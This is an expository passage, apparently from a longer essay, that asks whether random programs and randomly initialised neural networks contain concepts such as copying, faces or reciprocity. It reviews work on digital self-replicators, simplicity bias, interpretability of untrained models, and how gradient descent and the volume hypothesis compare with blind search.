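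Their formula, which uses only overall instruction frequencies, predicted a smaller gain, a factor of about 81. They suggest that the difference arises partly because the formula ignores how instructions depend on one another. At length 8, frequencies from the six replicators in their random sample raised the yield from 6 to about 2,300 per billion. Frequencies from the length-15 replicators raised it only to about 158, so a bias that helps find one kind of program can help much less with another.

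They also repeated the process, measuring frequencies in the replicators from each biased search and using them to bias the next one. Each round found more replicators, but the improvements got smaller.

A factor of 250 corresponds to about 8 bits of functional information. Those bits came from replicators that an unbiased search had already found. To bias a typewriter towards programs that make promises, someone would first need examples of such programs, or some other knowledge of which instructions they use. A helpful bias could also arise without anyone choosing it. Adami and LaBar note that chemical building blocks don't form equally often in nature, so some environments may happen to favour the blocks that self-replicating molecules need, while others make those blocks rarer.

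### A soup of interacting programs

Programs in these searches did not affect one another before the test. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) let random programs interact. They used BFF, an extension of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. A BFF program is a string of 64 bytes. Each byte can have 256 values, only ten of which are instructions.

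A run usually starts with 131,072 random programs, which the researchers call a primordial soup. In each round, or epoch, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair into a 128-byte string, runs the string, and cuts it in half. The string can change any of its own bytes as it runs, so either program can overwrite part of the other. The system does not reward any particular behaviour.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that these replicators arose mainly through interaction and self-modification, not simply through random starting programs or mutations. Takeovers were about as common when they turned mutation off. When they stopped runs after 128 epochs, only 3 in 1,000 had a takeover, compared with 22% when they added one hand-written replicator to the soup. A replicator present at the start would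 therefore often have had time to spread.

These experiments detected takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, because a soup full of copies compresses well. A replicator that appeared and soon died out would barely change this measurement.

In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test for whether an individual program is a self-replicator. Two members of the team also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The test runs a candidate with a partner made of random bytes, runs the resulting copy with a new random partner, and continues for five steps. It does this nine times with different random partners and checks whether the results still agree. A candidate counts as a self-replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes pass the comparison. The rest can vary because many replicators contain bytes that do nothing.

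They then compared how many programs they had to test, on average, to find one replicator.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested per self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Running the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, with frequencies measured in the soup shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
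| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction helps compared with choosing all byte values equally often, but a simple change to the frequencies helps much more, even without interaction. Most byte values do nothing in BFF, so making half of the bytes instructions removes much of the waste. The value 64 is useful because it is the distance between a position in one program and the same position in its partner, which makes it easier to copy every byte to the right place.

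Drawing a completely new program changes far more bytes than an interaction does, which may make this comparison unfair to the soup. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tried changing each byte with a small probability, at rates similar to those in the soup. With a probability of 1 in 200 and all values equally likely, they had to test 950 million programs per replicator, which is far worse than the soup. With the best frequencies from the table, they needed 1.9 million, which is still better than the soup. The soup's advantage therefore depends on the byte frequencies used in the random search, and choosing better ones took some knowledge of the language.

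Replicators still need interaction to spread. A program that changes only through its own mutations never copies itself over another, however good it is at copying. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far the soup could assemble longer sequences from pieces that programs had copied earlier. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but did not take over. Even when the researchers blocked all copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1, 40% of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs.

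### Languages that help or prevent copying

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran similar soups in other languages, with very different results. They designed a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself into the partner program. If all byte values are equally likely, one random program in 256 starts with that byte. Replicators that copied whole programs developed from this one-byte copier, and in almost every run replicators took over within 1,000 epochs.

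In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no replicators appeared. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allowed a replicator of 25 bytes, but random soups still produced none after billions of program runs. Replicators are possible in both versions, since hand-written ones often took over quickly when the researchers added them.

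SUBLEQ can carry out any computation that Forth can, but the invariance theorem guarantees only that a translation between them exists. That translation may be longer than any program in the soup, so for short programs, the choice of language can determine whether a search finds replicators almost every time or never.

Some systems can perform any computation but don't allow self-replication. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) describe one in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. It is a cellular automaton, a grid world of the same kind as the Game of Life, with moving heads that each work like a Turing machine. Each head can perform any computation by itself, but it stops as soon as it meets another head or enters a cell that another head has marked, so no head can pass anything to another. They prove that no pattern in this world can keep making copies of itself that go on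 to behave as it did.

A head in this automaton could still simulate a different world in which copying and trading were possible. But the heads themselves could never trade, however many there were. Anyone who claims that a random system with enough computing power would develop social behaviour therefore also needs to show that its parts can affect one another.

### After the first replicator

Once a program copies itself with occasional errors, natural selection can guide the search. LaBar and colleagues took 170 replicators from random searches and let each one evolve for 1,000 generations in an environment that favoured fast copying. Most at least doubled their fitness, but about 3% hardly improved. The researchers also rewarded the 58 length-15 replicators with extra processing time for performing logical operations on numbers. Each of the 58 evolved at least one such operation in at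 least one of ten attempts. The hand-written replicator did so in only one of ten, the worst result of all.

Many random replicators were poor copiers at first. Even without mutations from outside, none of those with 15 or 30 instructions made exact copies of themselves. LaBar and colleagues call them "proto-replicators", because their offspring differ from them but can still reproduce. Evolution can therefore begin with a program that copies itself inexactly, and such programs may be easier to find by chance.

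*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) studied whether copying and problem solving could develop together from random bytes. The experiment divided 524,288 programs into 32 groups. Each program was 32 bytes long and ran on the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. Each group had its own polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic or cubic function of the input. A program that gave the right answer for three test inputs became more likely to interact with another program. The system never copied programs itself, so a program that solved its problem but could not copy itself would eventually be overwritten.

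Both abilities emerged over a million epochs, often in the same programs. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later replicators used a built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which took only a few bytes. This left room for calculations, and the number of solved problems rose again.

The groups also needed to exchange programs, because isolated groups solved only the simplest polynomials. When 5% of interactions were with a partner drawn from the whole population, programs that could solve an easy problem sometimes reached a group with a harder one and evolved further there. The easier problems served as intermediate steps for cumulative selection.

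Programs in this system can evolve replication from scratch, but Cicala and colleagues also tested a version in which the system copied them. The population then solved more of the harder problems, because programs could use all their bytes for calculation and inherited them exactly. The researchers chose which calculations to reward, so the experiment does not show that mathematical ability would arise without rewards.

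### How far the counts extend

The searches found counting and copying. Both fall below the first of the four rungs, which requires an agent to respond differently depending on what another agent did. Minsky's counting machines had no other agent to respond to. BFF replicators have partners, but use them only as space to write in. To pass the test that Knierim and colleagues use, a program must copy itself successfully whatever its partner contains. A program that copied itself only into partners that had done a particular thing would be closer to rung 1, but it would fail this test.

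Some of the Z80 programs came slightly closer. Cicala and colleagues made interactions less likely for programs that took many steps to solve their problem. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early during the problem-solving test but not during interactions with partners. They could do this because the register that held the test input always contained zero during interactions, so they were responding to a difference in the experimental setup rather than to anything a partner did. The researchers list as a limitation that programs in their system cannot cooperate on problems.

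The absence of social behaviour from these results is weak evidence that it is rare, because nobody tested for it. A search for rung 1 would be quite practical. When players made no mistakes, a random strategy in Axelrod's 70-bit coding had about a one in 300,000 chance of being tit for tat, which makes it easier to find there than a self-replicator among Avida programs of any length in the table. But that coding already supplies the game, the two possible moves and a record of the other player's moves. Random programs in Avida or BFF would have to build some of this themselves, and nobody has measured how often they do.

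The frequency of replicators is not evidence that promises are also more common than they seem. Counting every working program instead of one exact sequence raised the figure for copying by a factor of 10<sup>14</sup>, but the increase for promising could be very different. Copying also has an unusual advantage because these languages contain instructions that move data from one place to another. Promising requires a program to keep track of a particular partner and what it owes them, and none of the languages has an instruction for that.

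The amount of functional information something requires, measured in bits, limits whether such searches could find it. One replicator in 228 million programs corresponds to about 28 bits. A computer testing a billion programs per second would test about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> in a year, enough to find something that requires about 55 bits. If a concept required 100 bits by the same measure, the same computer would need about 40 trillion years on average to find it.

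## Social structure in untrained neural networks

A random program often halts at once or does nothing, but a neural network with random weights turns every input into some output. Some researchers studying such networks have found features that seem to have meanings and units that respond to faces.

Networks start with random weights because, if all the weights were equal, the units in a layer would all compute the same thing and training would keep changing them in the same way. Programmers draw each weight separately, usually from a bell curve centred on zero, and choose the curve's width so that signals stay at a similar strength from layer to layer.

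### Why random weights often give simple functions

A single unit shows why some functions come up more often than others. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a third number, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The inputs have four combinations, so there are 16 possible functions. If the two weights and the third number can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Of these, 12 always output 0 and four always output 1. The other 11 each give a different function. The two constant functions therefore account for 16 of the 27 settings, although they are only two of the 16 possible functions.

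The inputs could also be two players' last moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 1 for cooperation. One setting in 27 then plays tit for tat, copying the other player's move, compared with one in 16 if coin tosses fill in the four responses. The unit is much more likely to ignore both players. No choice of weights, even outside these 27 settings, makes a single unit of this kind output 1 exactly when the two moves match, which requires at least one more layer.

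*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports an experiment on a larger version with seven inputs and two intermediate layers of 40 units each. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible functions. The experiment sampled up to 10 billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, whereas almost certainly none would have appeared even twice if all were equally likely.

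The counts fit a formula in which the function ranked r by frequency has a probability of about 1/(88.7r), so the most common function should appear in about 1.1% of draws. Extending the formula to the rarest function gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since 10 billion draws can't measure a probability far below one in 10 billion.

The common functions were also simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated each function's complexity by compressing the list of its 128 outputs, and compared the results with a theoretical limit:

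P(f) ≤ 2<sup>−aK(f) + b</sup>

Here P(f) is the probability of drawing the function f, K(f) is its estimated description length, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The formula resembles algorithmic probability, where an output's probability is roughly 2<sup>-K</sup>. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, it implies that complex functions are rare but not that every simple function is common.

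A network could take the six moves in Axelrod's three rounds of memory as inputs, and tit for tat would copy the opponent's last move and ignore the other five. Because of this simplicity bias, random weights would probably produce such a simple function far more often than a random table of 64 entries would.

### The bias depends on the design

Each complex function may be unlikely, but there are far more complex functions than simple ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how these two effects combine, again with seven inputs. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2<sup>K</sup>. In one of their networks, the probability of each function fell at about the same rate as K increased, so a randomly drawn function was about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

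They then drew the weights from a bell curve eight times as wide. Each of the simplest functions was still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function, but there are so few of them that nearly all draws now gave complex functions.

That network used a unit called tanh, which squashes its total into the range from −1 to 1. Many modern networks instead use ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared these and other designs by giving random networks a grid of points and treating the outputs as a picture. Nearly all the ReLU networks produced smooth, simple pictures, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. With tanh or sine units, the pictures became much more complex with larger weights or more layers.

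Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for simple pictures. Its random functions looked like white noise. They could train it, but it was practically useless. They suggest that designs such as ReLU became popular partly because their bias suits the patterns in real data. The usual measure for a "random network" therefore already contains some information about the world, much as Avida's instruction set contains information about copying.

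Simple behaviour need not be meaningful, though. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and had it generate 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) after a random first one. The sequences were easier to compress than random ones, but a sequence can be easy to compress just because it repeats itself.

### Units that respond to faces

Faces are probably the most social thing that researchers have looked for in untrained networks. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) used the design of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They kept its five convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the whole image, and removed the three classification layers that follow. They drew the remaining weights at random, then recorded how the 43,264 units in the fifth layer responded to greyscale images of faces, scrambled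 faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They controlled for differences in brightness, contrast, size and position.

A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces, on average, than to any non-face category. Each difference had to be large enough that chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 tests (p < 0.001). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units per network passed, or about 0.6% of the layer's 43,264 units. Chance alone would make about 22 units per network seem to prefer faces to one given category, and fewer would pass against every category, so false positives can't explain the result.

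Baek and colleagues also checked whether the units responded only to parts of faces. The units responded less to scrambled faces and to images that kept a face's texture but lost its overall shape. They responded more to new faces, including computer-generated ones and faces from other collections, than to other objects. Upside-down faces produced weaker responses than upright ones, as they do in monkeys. Face-selective units still appeared when the researchers varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of its usual value.

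To find out what a unit responded to most strongly without starting from photographs, they showed the network 2,500 images of light and dark blobs. They added the images together, giving more weight to those that made the unit respond strongly, and repeated this 100 times with new blobs added to the previous result. For face-selective units, the final images had a face-like layout. A different method gave similar results, but it used an image generator trained on natural photographs, so some of the structure in its images could have come from the generator.

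The same group had already reported face-selective units in a conference abstract, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020). In that experiment, they randomly rearranged AlexNet's weights and compared faces with 15 other categories. It supports the later result but isn't an independent replication.

### What the units have to do with faces

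These networks have no special tendency to respond to faces. In one analysis by Baek and colleagues, 772 units responded most to horns, 465 to faces, 107 to flowers, 63 to chairs and 7 to hands. When they tested 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found selective units for only 39. Categories tended to have more selective units if the network's responses to their images clustered tightly, apart from its responses to other images. Baek and colleagues think this happens when objects have a simple, distinctive shape. On that explanation, some units respond most to faces because of how faces look, not because they belong to people.

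People also chose the categories. Every random unit responds more strongly to some patterns than to others, so a researcher who compares thousands of units with a set of labelled photographs will find some that match a label. The term "face unit" describes this match. The unit would respond the same way to a painted mask or anything else with the right arrangement of light and dark.

Baek and colleagues showed that the responses of units in an untrained network contain enough information to detect faces. They trained a support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary between two labelled groups, on the network's responses to 40 face images and 40 non-face images, then used it to classify new images. It did almost as well using only the 465 face-selective units as it did using the whole layer.

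However, the support vector machine did about as well when trained on units that preferred hands, horns, flowers or chairs. Those units also respond differently to different categories, and the support vector machine learned from the labels which differences to use. This second system, called a readout, therefore supplied the distinction between faces and everything else. In terms of the four aspects of representation described earlier, the random network had states that carried information about faces, but nothing in the network used those states.

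Detecting faces also falls short of rung 2, because a unit that responds to all faces can't tell one partner from another. Such a unit could still be useful to a system that later learns. Baek and colleagues suggest that random wiring might give young animals a rough preference for faces, which experience then refines. In their networks, the face-selective units that remained after training became more selective when the training images included many faces and less selective when they included few.

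### Transformers with random inner layers

Language models are a more natural place to look for promises than image networks. Most are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens and can combine information from different positions. The input layer, or embedding, turns each token and its position into a list of numbers. The inner layers transform these lists, and the output layer uses the result to predict the next token.

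Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the input and output layers and left the inner layers random. They reasoned that if such a network could learn a task, the random layers must already be able to perform it once someone found the right way to encode the inputs and outputs. They tried four tasks:

- adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 199;
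- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the sequence;
- adding two ten-digit numbers;
- deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced.

The table gives the accuracy on new examples for networks with two inner layers and lists of 1,024 numbers.

| Task | Input and output layers trained | Only output layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder | 100% | 0.4% |
| Finding a marker's value | 100% | 17.7% |
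| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% |
| Balanced brackets | 100% | 92.3% |

Finding a marker's value resembles part of rung 2. If the markers were partners and the values were their last moves, the network would be looking up what a particular partner did. The network could find a marker's value reliably only after Zhong and Andreas had trained the input layer. With a random input layer and a trained output layer, it failed more than 80% of the time.

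Zhong and Andreas argue that the random networks succeed because training the input layer confines their lists of numbers to varying in a few directions, along which the random layers happen to perform the task. Narrow networks, which have shorter lists, offer fewer such directions. When the lists had only 16 numbers, accuracy on the marker task fell to 7.5%. They also trained random transformers in the same way to imitate other small transformers. Errors rose sharply as the lists in the target network grew from 12 to 32 numbers, even though the imitators' lists were much longer. This method may therefore not work for concepts that need many quantities to vary independently.

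The trained layers can also hold a lot of information. Zhong and Andreas trained a smaller network to memorize arbitrary pairings of numbers, which its random inner layers could not have contained in advance. The trained input and output layers stored about 107,000 bits, more than 20 times the 5,000 bits in the invented example of a program for promising. So if a transformer trained in this way made promises, the concept could have come entirely from the training.

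Zhong and Andreas trained the outer layers of a random network on simple stories that other language models had written, then had it write stories of its own. On average, its uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among about 14 equally likely tokens, compared with four for a fully trained network. Its sentences were mostly grammatical but muddled. In one story, a boy called Max "learned that sharing is caring". The network had learned which words to put together from its training stories, so the sentence isn't evidence that random weights contain a norm about sharing.

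Zhong and Andreas also discuss earlier studies showing that large random networks contain smaller networks that perform well without any change to their weights. Researchers find these smaller networks by deleting the other connections. But choosing which connections to keep adds information, as does picking a mind out of a simulated world. Each choice can add up to one bit, and a network may have millions of connections.

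### Features that seem to have meanings

Researchers often try to find out what a language model represents by training a sparse autoencoder on it. This second network rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. There can be tens of thousands of features, so another language model usually labels them by reading passages in which each feature is active and writing an explanation, such as "words about sharing". Researchers then test whether a language model can use the explanation to pick out the tokens that activate the feature.

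*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to versions of them with random weights. For the largest model, the explanations scored about as well in the random versions as in the trained one. The gap was wider for the smaller models.

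A control experiment by Heap and colleagues helps explain why. They took a trained model and gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared. The explanations then scored close to chance. In the ordinary random versions, a token always starts with the same list of numbers, and the random layers preserve enough of it for the autoencoder to detect the token later. If a feature is active whenever the word "promise" appears, a language model can label it "promises" and get a high score, even though the network doesn't treat promises differently from anything else. The label would be a wishful mnemonic, like McDermott's "UNDERSTAND".

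Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In random models, most features responded to one token or a few. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. A concept of promising, for example, should be active for "I'll be there, you have my word" as well as for sentences containing "promise". The range of tokens is therefore a better measure than the explanation scores for finding a difference between trained and random models. But a feature can respond to many tokens without being a concept, and the control with changing lists had the widest range.

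Other comparisons have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite a study that applied sparse autoencoders to chess models and found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful ideas in chess correspond less closely to rare individual tokens. Social relations may be more like chess, since whether someone has returned a favour depends on who did what to whom, not on any single word.

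### Testing for a relation instead of a word

A stricter test would therefore use examples that contain the same words but describe different relations. "Anji helped Bryce, then Bryce helped Anji" describes a returned favour. "Anji helped Bryce, then Anji helped Bryce" uses the same words equally often but describes no returned favour. Swapping the names gives two more sentences. A simple readout that adds up evidence from each word and its position can't classify all four correctly, for the same reason that a single unit can't detect whether two moves match. If the same readout succeeded using a random network's activity, the network must have combined information about the two helpers.

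That would still be a long way from a concept of reciprocity. A large random network combines its inputs in many ways, and training the readout on labelled examples could find a useful combination. The researchers should therefore also train readouts on arbitrary groupings of the sentences. If these were just as easy to learn, the network would have no particular tendency to represent returned favours. The researchers should then test the original readout, without further training, on new names and on other exchanges such as loans and repayments. Repeating this with many random networks would estimate how often the structure arises.

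A test for rung 3 could use sentences in which the token from the earlier example is moved while its owner is either watching or away, and check whether the network's activity reflects where the owner thinks the token is. For rung 4, the network would have to distinguish a broken promise from an equally disappointing outcome that involved no broken promise. The experiments on faces, arithmetic and token features did not test for either, so they provide no evidence that random weights produce a representation of another's belief or a norm.

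## How training differs from blind random search

A network usually starts with random weights, which training then changes. Training can reach settings that a blind search would almost certainly never draw. Guessing a seven-letter word shows why.

### Guessing a word with feedback

A blind search for "origins" redraws all seven letters on every attempt, so it needs about 8 billion attempts on average. Suppose instead that someone marks the correct letters after each attempt, and the searcher keeps those and redraws only the wrong ones. Each wrong letter has a 1/26 chance of coming up right on the next attempt, so a single letter takes 26 attempts on average. The searcher finishes the word when the last letter comes up right, which takes about 67 attempts on average.

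In 2010, the mathematician Herbert Wilf and the geneticist Warren Ewens published a general version of this result in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, which responds to the objection that evolution would have needed impossibly many mutations. A blind search for a word of L letters, each with K possible values, needs about K<sup>L</sup> attempts. A search that keeps the correct letters needs roughly K log L rounds (using the natural logarithm), because each round corrects about 1/K of the letters that are still wrong. With a 26-letter alphabet, doubling the length of the word adds only about 18 rounds. A string of 1,000 letters takes about 191 rounds with feedback and about 10<sup>1415</sup> attempts without it.

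Whoever marks the letters has to know the word, and the marks give the searcher all of the about 33 bits needed to specify "origins". Natural selection has no target word, but the environment supplies similar information when organisms with a useful variant leave more offspring. According to *counting arguments and ai*, mutation adds noise, while selection removes it and adds information.

### How much partial success must count

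Feedback on every letter is unusually detailed, and the search can succeed with much less. Suppose the searcher changes one random letter at a time, learns only how many letters are now right, and undoes any change that lowers the score. The searcher then needs about 470 attempts on average.

The search slows down sharply if small improvements earn no credit. If the marker gives credit only for a complete "ori" and a complete "gins", and the searcher redraws whichever part is still wrong, finding the word takes about 458,000 rounds. If the marker gives credit only for the whole word, the search is blind again and takes 8 billion rounds. The number of rounds depends mainly on the largest step that must be made without partial credit.

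The same applies to the invented 5,000-bit program for promising. If a search could build it in 500 steps of 10 bits each, and every step earned a reward, it would need about 1,000 tries per step, or about half a million tries. Guessing the whole program at once would take about 10<sup>1505</sup> tries. But if one of the steps needed 100 bits to be right at once, that step alone would take about 10<sup>30</sup> tries.

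Whether a step earns a reward depends on the environment. If no neighbour ever waived an obligation, the ability to recognise a waiver would not help, and selection would not favour it.

In some problems, partial successes don't help a search find a solution. Under the No Free Lunch theorems, which *counting arguments and ai* discusses, any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Most of those problems have scores with no pattern, so a near miss gives no more guidance than any other failure. Search can still work in practice because the problems people want to solve are not random draws from that set.

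### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent also depends on feedback about partial success. Suppose an observer trains a tiny network to predict whether a neighbour will hand over a token. The network has one input for signal Z and one for another signal, Y. Each input is 1 if the neighbour sent that signal and 0 if not. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The weights start at random values, 0.1 for Z and 0.4 for Y.

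The training data consists of two records. In one, a neighbour sent Z and then handed over a token, so the right answer is 1. The network predicts 0.1. In the other, a neighbour sent Y and handed over nothing, so the right answer is 0, but the network predicts 0.4. Squaring the two differences and adding them gives the error:

(0.1 − 1)<sup>2</sup> + (0.4 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.81 + 0.16 = 0.97

Gradient descent next calculates how the error changes with each weight. The slope is 2 × (0.1 − 1) = −1.8 for the Z weight and 2 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.8 for the Y weight, so a small increase in the Z weight would lower the error and a small increase in the Y weight would raise it. Gradient descent then moves each weight against its slope. If it moves each by a tenth of its slope, the Z weight rises to 0.28 and the Y weight falls to 0.32, which cuts the error to about 0.62. After 20 steps, the weights are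 about 0.99 and 0.005, and the error is close to zero.

In a larger network, a method called backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the weights together by working backwards from the output. Testing the weights one at a time would take at least one trial per weight.

This procedure contains nothing specific to tokens or signals. If the two records had shown tokens arriving after Y and not after Z, the same arithmetic would have moved the weights in the opposite direction. The information comes from the data and the objective, which is the rule for scoring the network's outputs. A record with a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit about which answer is right. The objective determines which distinctions are worth learning. An objective that scores only predictions about tokens rewards the network for distinguishing a broken promise from a failed forecast only if this improves those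 predictions.

The error also has to change gradually as the weights change. A unit that outputs only 0 or 1 usually gives the same output after a tiny change in its weights, so the slope is zero and gradient descent can't use it to determine how to adjust them. This is why the objective is usually a smooth measure of error rather than a count of mistakes.

### The chance of drawing one trained network

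In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated that weights drawn at random from the model's starting distribution would have about a 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup> chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained model. That is about the same as the chance of correctly guessing which atom in the observable universe has been picked at random, 4.5 million times in a row.

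"Almost exactly" here means within 0.01 nats of KL divergence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and KL divergence measures how far apart two models' probabilities are. A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits. Scherlis and Belrose averaged the divergence over 20 passages of text, about 11,000 tokens in total.

The researchers estimated the size of the matching region by starting from the trained weights and moving in a random direction until the behaviour differed by 0.01 nats. They repeated this in many directions and used the distances to calculate how much of the starting distribution's probability lay inside the region.

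This method tends to give a figure that is too low because the region is much longer in some directions than in others, and random directions mostly miss the long ones. A direction's contribution to the volume grows with its length raised to the power of the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a direction that is 1% longer contributes about 10<sup>134,000</sup> times as much. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by favouring directions in which behaviour seemed likely to change slowly, but they say it is still unclear how close they came to the true value. A large overestimate is very unlikely, so the figure is best treated as a lower limit.

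A comparison with coin flips also shows how much the choice of probability distribution matters. If a file stores each of the 31 million weights in 32 bits, coin flips would produce that exact file with a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>299,000,000</sup>. That probability is far higher than the one estimated for a near-match. This doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because training may have moved some weights to values that the starting distribution rarely produces.

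The figure also covers only the region around one trained network. It leaves out the duplicates that come from reordering units, but these make little difference. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10<sup>2,568</sup> possible orders, which would remove fewer than 3,000 of the 360 million zeros. More importantly, a random network could have social concepts without behaving anything like Pythia 31M. A network that understood promises perfectly but predicted different English words would fail the test. Conversely, Pythia 31M may have no social concepts. The estimate is therefore almost no guide to how likely a random network is to have one.

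### Reaching a good fit and choosing between good fits

Training is far faster than blind search at finding weights that fit the data. But many weight settings may fit the same data, and training might select among them much as a blind search would.

Suppose a network learns from a thousand exchanges in which neighbours sent signal Z and then handed over a token, and no one ever waived the obligation. A network that always expects the token would fit these records, but so would one that expects it unless someone has waived the obligation, so something other than the data has to determine which one training produces.

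Guess and check, the blind version of training, draws random weights until the resulting network gets every training example right. If two kinds of network both fit the data, it finds each in proportion to its share of the starting distribution. If training found them in the same proportions, researchers could in principle learn which concepts trained networks have by studying random networks that fit the same data.

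The volume hypothesis is that networks generalise well mainly because, among weights that fit the data, those that generalise fill more of the space. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a reason to expect training to favour functions that fill more of the space, which is that most gradient methods with some randomness are likely to find these functions first. Scherlis and Belrose find plausible a version in which the network's design makes simple functions common, because of the simplicity bias described earlier, and training picks reasonably fairly among the weights that fit. They think the strictest version, in which training samples exactly in proportion to volume, is probably false for real networks.

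They also tested one prediction of the volume hypothesis on an image-recognition network with 3.4 million weights. They trained one copy normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both did well on their ordinary training images, but the poisoned copy generalised worse, and they estimated that the region around it was smaller. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that volume caused training to reach one solution rather than another.

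In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain that if a random draw produces the target function with probability p, guess and check needs about 1/p draws. The data it needs grows only with log(1/p), because each example can rule out many wrong functions at once. A function with a probability of 2<sup>-5000</sup> would therefore need an impossible number of draws, although a dataset with thousands of examples might be enough to identify it.

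### Do random networks that fit the data generalise as well?

Researchers who disagree about this mostly compare guess and check with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a few training examples instead of all of them. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021) that SGD behaves approximately as if it started with each function's probability under random weights and then kept only the functions that fit the data. If so, the network's design matters more than the training method. Peleg and Hein object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) that the approximation behind this argument assumes infinitely wide networks.

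Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis under that name in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022). They used guess and check to find networks that generalised about as well as SGD-trained networks that fitted the training data with similar confidence.

Peleg and Hein traced that similarity to a poor choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight evenly from −1 to 1, which makes a network's outputs very large. With outputs that large, the measured error is almost zero once the network classifies every training example correctly, so the slopes SGD follows are tiny and training nearly stops. The boundary between the two categories may still lie very close to some examples, which makes mistakes on new images more likely.

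To test this, Peleg and Hein trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 images. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With properly scaled starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%. Guess and check stayed about the same, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which digit the network chooses.

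They then started SGD from networks that guess and check had already found. These networks made no mistakes on the training images, but further training raised their average accuracy on new images from 82.5% to 95%. In this experiment, the weights that generalised best filled only a small part of the space of weights that fitted the data, but SGD still found them.

Making networks wider helped SGD but made little difference to guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit to SGD. Adding layers always made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it, so they attribute the harm to the network's design.

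Most of these experiments used at most 32 training images, because guess and check soon becomes too slow as images are added. If a network's answers were random, it would get all 32 yes-or-no answers right about once in 4 billion draws. The SGD runs needed only 960 steps for 32 images, taking them two at a time and going through the full set 60 times.

### Measuring volume without drawing every network

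Other researchers have used methods from physics to estimate volumes that blind sampling could never reach. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that classified points on a spiral. "Entropy" here means the logarithm of the volume of weights that produce a given result. Among networks that made no mistakes on the training data, the results with the largest volume also had very high test accuracy.

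Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (2025; published in a journal in 2026). They used molecular simulation techniques to measure how the volume of weights depends on both training error and performance on new data. At low training error, the most common kind of network generally did as well as networks trained with SGD, or better. This advantage faded as networks got wider.

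This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein's results. Pakman and colleagues suggested that the amount of data might explain the difference, and tested this with 30, 300 and 600 training images. Their networks sorted images of digits or clothing into ten categories, and every weight was either −1 or 1. They estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy by taking a random walk, for up to 645 hours, that flipped a few weights at a time. The walk became less likely to return to combinations it had already visited often, so it reached even very rare ones.

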